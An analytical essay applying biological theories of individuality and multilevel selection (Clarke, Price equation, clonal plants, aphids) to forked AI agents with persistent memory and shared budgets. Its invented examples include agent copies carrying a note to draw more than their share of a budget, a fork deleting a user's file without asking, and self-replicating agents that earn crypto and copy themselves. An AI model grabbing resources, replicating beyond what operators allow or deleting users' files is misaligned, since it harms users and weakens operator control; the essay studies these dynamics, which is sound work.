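Two forks that run on the same model have identical weights, which makes them more alike in that respect than two cells of one tree. They come to differ in their memory. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) describes soul.py, an open-source program that keeps an agent's personality and values in one text file and a log of its interactions in another. The program adds to the log after every exchange, so two forks with separate logs would differ after their first exchanges.

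Forks with the same memories can also act differently, because a model's replies vary by chance. Identical agents can therefore vary in their traits, whereas Loxdale and Lushai write that a perfectly identical clone would have an average for every trait but no variation around it. Their claim is doubtful even for aphids, since genetically identical insects would grow to different sizes on good and bad plants.

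Menon's definitions help to separate chance from memory. They describe an agent's behaviour as a probability distribution,

B(A, t) = P(r | x, A, t)

which is the probability that agent A gives response r to input x at time t. An agent remains continuous with its earlier self if

D_KL(B(A, t) ‖ B(A, t′)) < ε

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and ε is a threshold that someone has to choose. Menon compares one agent at two times, but the same formula can compare two forks.

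Suppose an agent asks permission before deleting a file 70% of the time. A new fork does the same, so the divergence is zero, but if both face the same decision, there is a 42% chance that only one will ask. The fork then loses a file that its user needed, makes a note of it, and asks 95% of the time from then on. The divergence of the original from the fork is now about 0.32. Copies of the fork will inherit the note and probably the caution, but nothing from the earlier disagreements, which were due to chance.

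A test that collects only one answer to each question can't distinguish these cases. Menon's procedure for detecting "identity drift" collects one answer per question, turns the answers into a short code and compares it with an earlier code. It could therefore report drift in an agent whose memory hadn't changed.

Menon argues from the design of the software and doesn't measure how differently two agents with the same model but different memories behave. An experiment could measure this by forking an agent, letting the two copies work separately for a month, and then giving both the same tasks. The researchers would restore each copy's saved memory after every task so that the test didn't change it.

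Suppose copy A would succeed at 60% of such tasks in the long run, and copy B at 75%. Each is 7.5 percentage points from their average, so the variance between them is b = 0.075², or about 0.0056. A single pass or fail varies much more, with an average variance of w = 0.214 within each copy. If each copy does n tasks, the share of the variance in their scores that comes from memory is

b / (b + w/n)

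| Tasks per copy | Share of variance due to memory |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 34% |
| 200 | 84% |
| 2,000 | 98% |

Which copy scores higher on a single task is almost all luck. Over 200 tasks, the difference in memory accounts for most of the difference in scores. An operator who forks whichever copy did better yesterday may therefore mostly be rewarding luck, and would be more likely to pick the copy with the better memory by comparing long records.

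The researchers could then fork each copy ten times and test the new forks. If B's forks also succeeded about 75% of the time and A's about 60%, the difference would be heritable. The researchers could also move a single note from B to A to test whether it caused the difference, which would be much easier than moving one mutation between two aspens.

Chance differences can also become heritable. Two forks choosing between equally good software libraries may happen to pick different ones. That difference would normally end with the task, but if each fork records its choice in its notes, every later fork that inherits those notes will start with the same library. A fork that copies the conversation would inherit the choice even without a note.

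### How far memory resembles mutation

Memory entries resemble somatic mutations in a plant. They arise after the clone was founded, they make its parts different, and new copies can inherit them. Inheritance is, if anything, more reliable in agents, because a full fork receives everything in its source's memory, whereas most of the grain aphid's mutations were in body cells, so daughters couldn't inherit them.

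Forked agents' memories diverge much faster than the DNA of dividing cells. Suppose two forks start with the same 1,000 log entries and each adds 50 a day. After 30 days each has 2,500 entries, of which only 40% are in the other's log. Two human cells 40 divisions apart differ at about 144 bases in six billion. Many mutations happen when a cell copies its DNA, but an agent's memory changes while it works. A computer normally copies a file without error, so forty forks in a row with no work between them would leave the copies identical.

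Many log entries probably have little effect, like many mutations outside the coding parts of DNA. The first version of soul.py put the whole log into the model's prompt every time. A later version searches the log and, for most questions, retrieves only the five most relevant entries. An entry the search never retrieves can pass from fork to fork for years without changing what any fork does.

Mutations also don't arise because a plant needs them, whereas agents write notes in response to what has happened to them. Menon calls agents "Lamarckian machines", after the idea that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives, and says living things can't do this. That is too strong for plants, since Pinot meunier acquired its mutation while growing and passed it to every cutting. The contrast holds better for how changes arise, because the vine's mutation wasn't a response to anything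 the vine had learned. An agent can still record a mistaken lesson, though, and a fork will inherit it as faithfully as a good one.

The peach-potato aphid is a closer biological match. When farmers stop spraying insecticide, some highly resistant lineages lose their resistance over several generations, although they keep the extra genes for the enzyme. Chemical marks on the DNA control whether those genes are active. Lushai and Loxdale call this kind of response to the environment a form of "near-Lamarckism". Like an agent's notes, the marks can change while the underlying code stays the same. But they adjust how existing genes are used and can't record something as specific as a user's preferences.

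People can also edit an agent's memory directly, with finer control than a gardener has when cutting a green shoot off a variegated maple. An operator can delete one entry without changing the rest of the agent, restore last week's file, or copy a useful note to every fork. If the operator merged all the forks' notes each night, the forks would never differ by more than a day's work. Without merging, the copies would soon have very different memories, and the operator would need to find out whether those differences affected which copies survived.

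## When differences between copies change which copies survive

Ten forks of one agent may have ten different memories after a month of separate work and still be equally likely to be running next year. Selection among them requires heritable variance in fitness, meaning inherited differences that change how long copies last or how often someone forks them. Clarke uses this requirement to decide what botanists should count.

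### Why biologists don't count pig cells

A pig's cells differ slightly and divide at different rates, but biologists can ignore these differences when they study how pigs evolve. Clarke gives several reasons. Mutations in other cells don't reach the eggs or sperm, and each pig develops from a single cell. Skin stops cells from moving between pigs, and the immune system destroys some mutant cells. Biologists have based rival definitions of the individual on these features, but Clarke thinks the features matter only because they allow little selection among the cells of one pig.

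Plants lack some of these features but may have other mechanisms with the same effect. Clarke looks for them by asking four questions about any collection of parts:

- Do the parts differ in heritable ways that aren't genetic?
- Do they differ genetically?
- Do the genetic differences affect fitness?
- Are the genetic differences heritable in the long term?

A mechanism that makes one of the answers "no" gives the collection some individuality. But genetic uniformity isn't enough on its own, because selection can act on any heritable difference. Clarke (2013), in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, uses the example of *Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside aphids. Different strains affect an aphid's chances of reproducing, and mothers pass their strain to their young. Norfolk Island pines also inherit something besides genes, since a cutting from an upright shoot grows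 upright, while one from a horizontal branch keeps growing sideways. Similarly, forks inherit an agent's notes while the weights stay the same.

For Clarke, an individual needs two kinds of mechanism, one that suppresses competition among its parts and one that lets selection act between it and others like it. The parts of a human muscle cell hardly compete with one another, but selection among muscle cells has no lasting effect, so nobody studying human evolution needs to count them. Both kinds of mechanism can work well or badly, so individuality comes in degrees and can exist at several levels at once. She advises counting at every level where heritable differences in fitness are too large to ignore.

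### How connected ramets share food

Ramets that stay joined can pass water and nutrients to one another, and Clarke distinguishes two kinds of sharing. In "egalitarian" sharing, every ramet gets what it needs regardless of what it contributes, so a ramet with a harmful mutation may do nearly as well as its neighbours. In "capitalistic" sharing, fast-growing ramets draw resources away from slow ones, which increases differences in fitness. Supporting weak ramets can keep other species from becoming established in a stable habitat where plants compete for space, but in patchy soil it could waste resources on ramets in bad spots.

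*Clonal integration* (Abrahamson, Anderson and McCrea, 1991) tested nutrient sharing in tall goldenrod. The researchers grew clones of two sister ramets in sets of three connected pots, so that they could feed either sister or the old underground stem from which both had grown. The old stem and its roots shared nutrients with the sisters, but any sharing between the sisters was too slight to affect their growth significantly. The sisters competed for nutrients through the old stem, and larger ramets inhibited the growth of smaller ones.

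Abrahamson and colleagues suggest that this may benefit the whole genet, which would produce fewer ramets in poor soil and make better use of good soil. Someone who counts genets could therefore see the competition as one plant investing its food sensibly. Under Clarke's criterion, the competition matters for a different reason. If one sister grew faster because of a mutation, this kind of sharing would increase her advantage, and her daughter ramets could inherit the mutation. The experiment shows that larger ramets can hold back smaller ones, but a ramet that is large only because it had more fertiliser has no gene for size to pass on.

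Competition within a single tree can be even more one-sided. In conifers, one growing point can suppress the others. Clarke cites a model in which a mutation's fate is "double or nothing". Unless the mutation helps its branch enough to become the main growing point, it has almost no chance of being inherited.

Ramets share resources only when they are connected, so the group that matters may be the connected ramets rather than the genet. Tuomi and Vuorisalo call this group the "structural unit". It is smaller than a genet when some runners have snapped, and it can include parts of several genets when their roots graft together. At one site that Clarke mentions, grafts between aspen clones were as common as grafts within a clone. A botanist who recorded only ramets and genets could therefore miss the group whose members feed one another.

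### Plants that work as one

In *Plant Individuality: A Physiological Approach*, Yilmaz and Dupré (2025) ask which parts of a plant function together, whether or not selection acts on them as a unit. They focus on how plants move food from "sources", such as leaves making sugar, to "sinks", such as growing fruit. When the soil lacks a mineral, the roots become stronger sinks and receive more sugar, which lets them grow in search of the mineral. Hormones and other signals coordinate these changes without a central organ. On this approach, parts that interact more strongly with one another than with their surroundings can count as one physiological individual.

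The boundary of an individual depends on what the researcher is studying. A botanist tracing nutrients through Pando's roots might treat the whole grove as one individual. But a chemical signal that travels through the air may strongly affect a neighbouring trunk and barely reach a distant one. Yilmaz and Dupré suggest that someone studying such signals might do better to treat the trunks as separate individuals that interact to different degrees. They compare this with asking how many rivers make up the Amazon, which has no single right answer, though some ways of dividing the river would make no sense.

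Parts can coordinate closely and still leave different numbers of descendants, so physiological individuality doesn't determine how to count fitness. For example, a trunk could signal an insect attack to its neighbours and also carry a mutation that lets it send up twice as many new trunks. For Clarke's purposes, a connection between trunks matters if it changes how much they differ in heritable fitness.

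### Aphid soldiers

Aphids in a clone can affect one another's survival even though no runners connect them. In some species, the mother and her daughters live inside a gall, a hollow swelling on a plant, and some of the young are soldiers that attack predators. A soldier may die in the attack, and in some species soldiers never breed. If we count only each aphid's own offspring, a sterile soldier has zero fitness. Soldiers persist because the clone-mates they protect carry the same genes and produce more soldiers.

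Aphids that share a gall don't always belong to the same clone. In *Genetic conflict and conditional altruism in social aphid colonies*, Abbot, Withgott and Moran (2001) found that an average of 41% of the aphids in the galls they studied came from elsewhere. When they put fruit fly larvae into galls as stand-in predators, the intruders behaved selfishly. Selection should favour this, since an intruder that dies defending another clone doesn't help its own. Such a gall is rather like a group of grafted trees, in which parts of several clones survive or die together.

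It isn't clear how intruders know they are among another clone. *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids* reports very little evidence that aphids can tell clone-mates from others, although *Self and non-self recognition affects clonal reproduction and competition* reports that pea aphids can. An intruder might not need this ability, because having left its birthplace would be a good enough cue.

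Shared descent also doesn't guarantee that clones will help each other. According to *Ecological correlates of sociality in Pemphigus aphids*, only about 1% of aphid species are social, though sociality has probably evolved at least 17 separate times among them. Most aphids reproduce clonally without producing soldiers. Similarly, two forks of an agent share a fate only if what one does affects what happens to the other.

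### Four ways to share memory and money

Forked agents can share memory, the budget that pays for their model calls, or both. Suppose an operator runs ten forks, each of which earns $100 a month from jobs, spends $100 a month and has $60 saved. One copy then writes a note that either raises the monthly income of any agent using it by $20, if the note is useful, or lowers it by $20, if the note is harmful. The table assumes that copies with a shared budget split gains and losses equally, and that nobody corrects the note.

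| Arrangement | Useful note | Harmful note |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory and budget | Writer gains $20 a month | Writer runs out of money in 3 months |
| Shared memory, private budgets | Each copy gains $20 a month | Each copy runs out in 3 months |
| Private memory, shared budget | Each copy gains $2 a month | All run out together in 30 months |
| Shared memory and budget | Each copy gains $20 a month | All run out together in 3 months |

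When each copy has its own memory and budget, the note changes only the prospects of the copy that wrote it. If that copy spends its extra income on forks, the forks inherit the note and can earn more too. Selection among copies can act most strongly under this arrangement, as it can among strawberry plants once their runners have broken.

If the copies share a memory but each covers its own costs, a note that one copy writes affects every copy's prospects and gives the writer no advantage. The copies can still differ in income because they do different jobs, but a fork assigned to another job wouldn't inherit that difference. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a similar shared benefit in a group of persistent agents. When one agent exposed a fraudulent marketplace, the community flagged it for the others, so they didn't each have to discover the fraud themselves. A mistaken warning could spread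 just as easily.

Copies that share a budget but keep private memories are the closest match to joined ramets. If the budget is split equally, a copy that writes a useful note gains no more than its neighbours, and if a copy writes a harmful note, the other nine keep it running. The operator might even fork that copy and pass the harmful note on. If the operator instead gave more of the budget to the copies that earn most, a useful note would improve its writer's prospects and worsen the others', as capitalistic sharing does for a fast-growing ramet.

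When copies share both a memory and a budget, a note written by one helps or harms them all, and they all run out of money together. This is the best case for counting the group as one individual, provided it also competes with other groups. The copies can still be in the middle of different conversations, so an operator could favour one of them for something it has not yet written to memory.

Budgets can also be partly shared. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a proposal for agents that would earn their own money and copy themselves, discusses separate wallets, one shared wallet and a tax. Under the tax, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays part of any surplus into a wallet it shares with the developer. At a 25% rate, the copy that wrote the useful note would keep $15 of its extra $20, which would reduce its advantage over the other copies but not remove it.

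As with grafted aspens, a group of agents that shares resources needn't match a clone. If five of the ten forks work for one customer and five for another, and each five share their own memory and budget, the clone contains two groups. If one customer also lets its five forks share notes with three unrelated agents, a harmful note from one of those forks can damage eight agents from up to four clones. The note would not affect the other customer's five forks, though they belong to the same clone as the fork that wrote it.

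### Who decides which copies continue

A person or a program usually decides which agents to fork and which to delete, whereas no one has to choose which ramets survive in plants. A user who forks a useful coding session and abandons another is choosing between copies. An operator who closes a project may end a whole group, including copies with excellent notes. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, the copies share a wallet, so the developer could stop the entire group by withdrawing the money. A developer who withdraws a model's weights affects every clone that depends on them.

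Some research systems automatically choose which agents to copy. The Darwin Gödel Machine produces coding agents that modify their own code, tests them on a benchmark and keeps an archive from which it can make further variants. As *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains, the underlying models stay frozen, so the variants differ in their code. A variant's score affects its chances of having descendants, but one that isn't chosen can remain in the archive and be chosen later.

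According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine starts from a single coding agent. If we treat each modified copy as a fork, every agent in its archive belongs to one clone. Anyone who counted only clones would record one individual and miss all the selection among its copies.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's promise from the results of its whole clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 of 100 tasks and its descendants solve 90 of 300, while agent B solves 40 of 100 and its descendants solve 165 of 300. A scores higher on its own, but B's clade has solved 51% of its tasks, against 35% for A's. The system then draws a random number for each clade from a probability distribution based on the clade's successes and failures, and copies from the clade with the highest draw. B's clade would usually win, though a clade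 with few results would still have a fair chance of a high draw.

This is a documented case of a system choosing among agents by their descendants' performance. But a clade can begin at any agent in the tree, so it is usually only a branch of a clone. The measure also covers only how well the descendants do on tasks, not how many there are or how long they last.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a system that passes experience between branches. The system selects a group of parent agents and produces a new group of the same size. Each new agent has its own code but draws on the experience of the whole parent group. A lesson that one parent learns can therefore improve another parent's offspring, which makes it harder to tell which parent to credit.

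Spore.fun, an experiment by Marvin Tong of the Phala Network, leaves much of the selection to a market. Under the rules reported in *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two children when the total value of its crypto tokens reaches a set threshold, which was 500,000 at the time. If the value falls too low, the agent "dies" and any assets left in its wallet return to its parent. The rules apply to each agent separately, but a parent can benefit from a child's death because it receives those assets. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that online attention and interactions with people and other agents also affect the agents. An agent might therefore reproduce because it was fashionable among traders, which would give its children no inherited advantage. To show that the market was selecting for a heritable trait, researchers would need to find that children with the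 trait also tended to do better.

Financial pressure can change what agents do without determining which of them survive. When budgets fell in OpenLife, the agents changed strategy, for example by moving to platforms that suited them better. One compiled its essays into a book, which a stranger bought for $5 on day 85. This was the first income any of the agents had earned independently, outside an assigned task, so independent earnings can't have determined which agents survived until then.

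Since operators set most of these rules, the mechanisms that would make a clone an individual may lie outside the clone. Clarke leaves open whether such mechanisms count, but suggests they might be enough, especially early in the evolution of a new kind of individual, if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable. An operator who merged all the forks' notes every night and divided the budget equally would leave little room for selection among them. If the operator stopped doing both, the same forks could become competitors within weeks. Researchers could detect the change from logs that recorded each copy's notes, who forked or deleted it, and why.

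## Fitness calculated per copy, per clone and at both levels

A log of which copies an operator forked and deleted, and which notes each one carried, is enough to calculate fitness per copy, per clone or at both levels. The three calculations can give different answers about which agents are doing well. Botanists found the same problem in plants, and they have worked out when counting only clones is safe and what errors it causes otherwise.

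### When a clone's size is enough

Harper's count (present size plus births minus deaths) is a short form of an equation for any population, which Harper and White (1974), in *The Demography of Plants*, write as

N(t+1) = N(t) + births − deaths + immigration − emigration

Immigration and emigration do not apply to a clone defined by descent, because a copy that moves to another server still belongs to that clone. They matter for a group of agents that share a budget, since an operator can move copies from one budget to another.

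Harper and White described a plant population with two numbers: N, the number of genets, and η (eta), the number of ramets or other units in each genet. A field with 20 genets of 50 ramets each has 1,000 ramets. They thought N mattered to biologists studying evolution, and both numbers mattered to those studying how much a field produces. They also gave each species two rates of increase, one through seeds and one through the growth of each genet. Colonising species tend to put a lot into producing seeds early, while species that occupy the same ground for a long time tend to put more into vegetative growth.

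Consider a clone of ten agents that has 12 forks and two deletions in a month. It grows to 10 + 12 − 2 = 20, so each copy leaves two on average, counting itself if it survives. In general, if n copies leave an average of w̄ each, the clone's next size is

n × w̄

A clone's growth therefore matches the average success of its copies, but it may not match the success of any particular copy. One copy might produce all 12 forks and so leave 13 copies, counting itself, while seven others leave one each and the two that the operator deleted leave none. If only the successful copy carried a useful note, the share of copies with that note would rise from one in ten to 13 in 20, and a record of the clone's size wouldn't show it.

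Clone size therefore reliably indicates how the copies are doing only if they inherit nothing that makes their prospects differ. Predicting next month's growth from this month's also requires assuming that those prospects stay the same as the clone grows.

### What crowding does to the count

Plants rarely meet that last condition for long. Harper and White describe growing duckweed, a tiny floating plant, from a single frond in a beaker. Fronds bud off daughters that separate from them, and at first the number of fronds grows exponentially. Once they cover the surface, growth depends on how much light and food the beaker supplies. Finally, the lowest fronds die in the shade as fast as new ones appear. Harper and White compare the whole population to "a single plant that happens to fall to pieces when it is growing". In the last phase the population's size stays constant, but one type of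 frond could be replacing another as fronds are born and die.

They also report an experiment in which botanists sowed perennial ryegrass at densities that differed by a factor of 30. After 20 weeks, every plot had about the same density of ramets, but the number of surviving genets differed greatly between plots. The plots reached similar ramet densities partly because the genets produced different numbers of ramets and partly because some genets died out.

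Pedersen and Tuomi (1995), in *Hierarchical Selection and Fitness in Modular and Clonal Organisms*, worked out when such counts agree by comparing growth rates at different levels of a plant in three mathematical examples. The rate was the same at every level in the two examples without crowding, but it differed between levels in the third, where growth depended on density.

A simple case shows why the rates agree without crowding. Suppose each ramet leaves 1.5 ramets a year in its own genet, on average, and half a seedling that founds a new genet. Starting from one genet with a single ramet, the expected numbers are:

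| Year | Ramets | Genets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 16.5 |

The number of ramets doubles every year, and by the fifth year the number of genets nearly doubles too. If the field has room for only 32 ramets, the number of ramets stops growing there, but the number of genets can still fall as some lose their last ramet, or rise as seedlings replace dead ramets. If places for seedlings to start were scarce instead, the number of genets would level off while each genet kept adding ramets.

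Pedersen and Tuomi conclude that how crowding limits growth determines which level to use, and that no level is fundamental in advance. The choice therefore can't be settled by definition. Two populations of the same strawberry species might need different counts if one is short of space for ramets and the other is short of places for seedlings.

### How to add up the parts of a clone

Counting fitness for a whole clone requires a rule for adding up its parts. Gardner and Mangel (1999), in *Modeling Investments in Seeds, Clonal Offspring, and Translocation in a Clonal Plant*, modelled one season in the life of a clonal plant to see how much the choice of rule matters. In each of ten periods, a parent ramet can use the sugar it makes to grow, set seed, start a new ramet or feed one it has already started. The model works backwards from the end of the season to find the choice at each step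 that gives the genet the highest expected fitness.

The measure of fitness at the end of the season, for a parent of biomass B₁ and an offspring ramet of biomass B₂, is

B₁ᶻ + B₂ᶻ

The exponent z sets how much a ramet's size matters relative to the number of ramets. For example, it determines how a genet with one ramet of eight units compares with a genet with two ramets of four units each.

| Value of z | One ramet of 8 units | Two ramets of 4 units |
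|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 32 |

Only the number of ramets matters when z is zero, and only their total biomass matters when z is one. Above one, a large ramet is worth more than several small ones with the same total biomass. Gardner and Mangel suggest that a high z may suit crowded places, where a big ramet captures more than its share of resources. Seeds have a separate parameter, q, which is the fitness gained per unit of biomass the plant puts into them.

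The plant's best strategy depends on these numbers. As z rises towards one, it shifts from producing seeds to producing new ramets. Above one, it shifts towards growth and feeding existing ramets. With the starting values of z = 1 and q = 0.1, producing seeds is never the best choice. It becomes worthwhile only if q exceeds 0.9, if z falls to zero, or if ramets face more than a 20% risk of death in each period, which would leave only 13% of them alive at the end of the season.

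Clonal plants do flower, so at least one of the starting values must be wrong. Gardner and Mangel note that death rates in the field are usually much lower than 20% a period. They also doubt that z is close to zero, because a plant would then never keep feeding its established ramets, and many do. They think the most likely explanation is that the few seeds that succeed contribute far more than their low success rate suggests. Researchers can therefore use behaviour to rule out some measures of fitness, though several combinations of values may fit that behaviour equally well.

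When ramets share risks, having many of them protects the genet less, so the best strategy in the model is to start fewer new ramets and give more support to existing ones.

Agents raise a similar question about size and number. An operator could have one copy with eight months of notes or two copies with four months each. The single copy may be worth more if later notes build on earlier ones, as they might on a long project, while two copies may be worth more if the work consists of separate small jobs. A measure that only counted copies would always favour the pair.

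The strategy in Gardner and Mangel's model is always the one that is best for the genet, so the model can't be used to study what happens when a trait helps one ramet and harms the others.

### Sharers and takers

An invented example with two clones, F and G, can show this for agents. Each clone has ten copies and its own budget, which pays for its work and its forks. Some copies are "takers", whose memory includes a note to draw more than their share of the budget. The others are "sharers". Every fork inherits the note if its source has it. If p is the share of takers in a clone, then after a month

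- a sharer leaves 3 − 2.5p copies
- a taker leaves 3.5 − 2.5p copies

counting itself if it survives. A taker always leaves half a copy more than a sharer in the same clone. But for every additional taker among the ten, all the copies in the clone leave a quarter of a copy less, because there is less money for everyone. F starts with two takers and G with eight.

| | Clone F | Clone G | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
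| Takers at the start | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Copies left by each sharer | 2.5 | 1 | 2.2 on average |
| Copies left by each taker | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 on average |
| Sharers after a month | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Takers after a month | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Takers' share after a month | 23.1% | 85.7% | 45% |

Takers become more common within both F and G, yet they fall from 50% to 45% of all copies. Most sharers are in F, which grows much faster, so sharers gain overall even though they do worse than takers in the same group. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

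Clarke imagines a botanical version in which a mutation makes ramets grow quickly by drawing on food their connected neighbours produced. A botanist would see the mutants outgrowing the ramets around them and expect the mutation to spread. But it could become rarer if groups with many mutants ran so short of food that they grew much less than other groups.

The fitness of these agents depends on what we count. Per copy, takers have an average fitness of 1.8 and sharers 2.2. For a plant, a ramet's fitness would also include its seeds, as in Fagerström's sum. Per clone, F has a fitness of 2.6 and G has 1.4 if growth counts as fitness. If only new clones count as offspring, both have a fitness of zero, because there are still only two clones.

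### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that can combine the count per copy with the count per clone. It tracks the average of any trait in a population. In Clarke's notation,

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, not Gardner and Mangel's exponent. In the example, z is 1 for a taker and 0 for a sharer, so the average, z̄, is the proportion of takers. The number of copies an individual leaves is w, and its average, w̄, is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. The change in the proportion of takers over the month is Δz̄.

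Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with the trait tend to leave more copies and negative if they tend to leave fewer. To calculate it, take the average of w × z and subtract the average of w times the average of z. Since z is 0 for sharers, only takers contribute to the average of w × z, which is 18 ÷ 20 = 0.9:

0.9 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.10

The term E(wΔz) accounts for imperfect inheritance. For each individual, Δz is the difference between its trait and the average trait of the copies it leaves, and E is the average over all individuals. In the example every fork inherits the note exactly, so this term is zero. It would be nonzero if some forks lost the note when their logs were condensed.

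The right-hand side is therefore −0.10. Dividing by the mean fitness of 2 gives −0.05, which is the fall from 50% to 45%.

So far this only repeats the count per copy. But the covariance can be split into selection within clones and selection between them:

Cov(w, z) = E(Cov within each clone) + Cov(W, Z)

W is the average fitness of a clone's copies, and Z is its share of takers. Within F, the average of w × z is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6, and the covariance is

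0.6 − (2.6 × 0.2) = +0.08

Within G it is 1.2 − (1.4 × 0.8), which is also +0.08, so the average within clones is +0.08. To find the covariance between clones, treat F and G as two individuals:

(2.6 × 0.2 + 1.4 × 0.8) ÷ 2 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.18

| Part of the equation | Value | Effect on takers' share |
|---|---|---|
| Selection within clones | +0.08 | +4 points |
| Selection between clones | −0.18 | −9 points |
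| Total | −0.10 | −5 points |

Dividing the values in the middle column by the mean fitness of 2 gives the effects on the right. Takers gain four points by outdoing the sharers in their own clone and lose nine because clones with many takers grow slowly.

We could also apply the first equation to the clones, as if each were an individual, and the covariance would be −0.18. The +0.08 would reappear as imperfect inheritance, because the share of takers rises from 20% to 23.1% in F and from 80% to 85.7% in G. When we count clones, selection among the copies within them looks like a failure of the clones to keep their own character. As Clarke notes, Price saw that selection at a lower level always shows up this way at the level above.

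### Four months of the same rules

If the operator lets both clones go on growing under the same rules, the takers' share falls for three months and then starts to rise. (The numbers of copies are averages, so they needn't be whole.)

| Month | Share of all copies in F | Takers in F | Takers in G | Takers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 23% | 86% | 45% |
| 2 | 79% | 27% | 90% | 40.3% |
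| 3 | 88% | 31% | 94% | 37.9% |
| 4 | 94% | 35% | 97% | 38.5% |

The fall comes from F outgrowing G, but by the start of the fourth month 88% of the copies are already in F, so a further shift towards F makes little difference. Meanwhile, takers keep gaining inside F. If we weight each clone by its number of copies, selection between clones weakens from −0.18 in the first month to −0.083 in the fourth, while selection within clones strengthens from +0.08 to +0.097. The fourth month's total is +0.014. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 2.24 gives a rise of about 0.6 percentage points in the takers' share.

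Under these rules, the takers would eventually take over both clones. Each copy would then leave only one copy a month and growth would stop, whereas a clone of only sharers would triple every month. The sharers' early success depended on a difference between the two clones, and nothing in the example creates new differences between clones once F vastly outnumbers G.

An operator who tests random samples of copies at intervals to avoid choosing a unit would still need to know how representative each sample was and how long to wait between samples. Clarke (2010), in *The Problem of Biological Individuality*, raises both problems for a similar suggestion about living things, which is to sample bits of biomass at intervals and track their genes. A sample taken only from F would show takers becoming more common from the start, and samples taken in months 0 and 4 would show a fall from 50% to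 38.5% and miss the upturn.

### Fresh starts and limits on size

The takers gain within a clone only when it contains both kinds of copy. An operator could remove the mixture by putting each clone through a bottleneck, deleting all but one randomly chosen copy and forking that copy until the clone has ten again.

Suppose the operator does this at the start of the example, with 100 clones like F and 100 like G. Each clone like F has a 20% chance of ending up with only takers, and each clone like G has an 80% chance. On average, 100 of the 200 restarted clones contain only takers and 100 contain only sharers, so takers still make up half of all copies, but copies now differ only between clones. Over the next month, the 1,000 sharers leave three copies each and the 1,000 takers leave one each, so the takers' share drops to 25%, compared with 45% if the clones had stayed mixed. In the Price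 equation, selection within clones is zero and selection between clones is −0.50.

With only one clone of each kind, the result would depend heavily on luck. There is a 68% chance that one clone ends up with only takers and the other with only sharers, a 16% chance that sharers are lost, and a 16% chance that takers are lost.

Restarting the clones every month wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of takers any further. If the operator founds one new clone from each old one, the sharers' clones gain no advantage from growing faster, and half the new clones will again be takers. If the operator instead picks founders at random from all the surviving copies, the faster-growing clones found more new ones. The takers' share would then fall to 10% after the second month and to 3.6% after the third. Sharers could still become takers by writing the harmful note themselves, and the next restart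 would remove the resulting mix of sharers and takers but might not remove the note.

A limit on size can have the opposite effect. If the operator deletes copies at random every month until each clone is back to ten, F's faster growth doesn't increase its share of the copies. Takers make up 23.1% of one clone and 85.7% of the other, or 54.4% of all copies. That is up from 50%, whereas without the limit their share would have fallen. If the operator instead cuts the total back to 20, choosing at random from all 40 copies, the expected share of takers stays at 45%. Pedersen and Tuomi's warning about crowding applies here too, because the two limits leave the same number of copies but favour different ones.

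### What each count gets wrong

According to Clarke, counting only genets and counting only ramets lead to different kinds of mistake. A botanist who counts only genets measures how each genet's traits affect its growth, but assumes that its ramets are all the same. If selection also acts among ramets, the botanist's predictions will be wrong.

For F and G, this means using the −0.18 and leaving out the +0.08, which predicts a fall of nine points, to 41%, when the true figure is 45%. The error grows with time. After four months, takers would make up 38.5% of all copies and their share would be rising, but someone who assumed that F would always have 20% takers and G 80% would expect 24.7%, falling towards 20%.

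Counting only clones exaggerates the change here because selection within clones opposes selection between them. When both favour the same trait, counting only clones tends to underestimate the change. Suppose F and G instead contain a useful note that affects only its carrier, so that copies with the note leave three copies each and copies without it leave two. If two copies in F and eight in G carry the note, the share of copies with it rises from 50% to 60% in a month. Counting only clones would give a rise to just 53.6%.

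Counting only ramets, or only copies, avoids this mistake. The average taker left 1.8 copies and the average sharer 2.2, which gives the correct figure of 45%. Clarke objects that this count hides the cause. The takers' note benefits the copy that carries it, though the averages make it look harmful. If one of the two takers in F lost its note, it would leave 2.75 copies instead of three, while each of the other nine copies in F would leave a quarter of a copy more. Takers do worse on average because most of them share a budget with many other takers.

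Clarke calls this a philosophical error rather than an empirical one, since the prediction is right. But the prediction is right only if someone remeasures the copies' fitness each month. An operator who assumed that takers would always leave 1.8 copies and sharers 2.2 would expect 30.9% takers after four months, well below the true 38.5%.

It would also matter if the operator regrouped the copies. If the same 20 copies were divided so that each budget supported five takers and five sharers, the groups would not differ, and selection could not favor one over the other. Takers would leave 2.25 copies each and sharers 1.75, so the takers' share would rise to 56.25%. The averages from the original grouping would still predict 45%, so an operator who knew only those averages would have no reason to expect regrouping to help the takers.

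Plant studies suggest that grouping matters outside invented examples. Donohue (2003) found that selection between groups was more prevalent in the sample with the most genetic structure. Donohue (2004) found that the strength and direction of selection between groups in sea rocket, a shore plant, changed unpredictably with density. Researchers who measure selection between clones of agents under one set of limits would therefore have to be cautious about applying the result under other limits.

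The Price equation can't show that clones matter as units. With the useful note, the covariance between clones was +0.09, although no copy affected any other. G grew faster only because more of its copies carried the note. Pedersen and Tuomi make the general point that fitness can vary at one level while the causes act at another. The relevant group may not even be a clone, as with grafted aspens.

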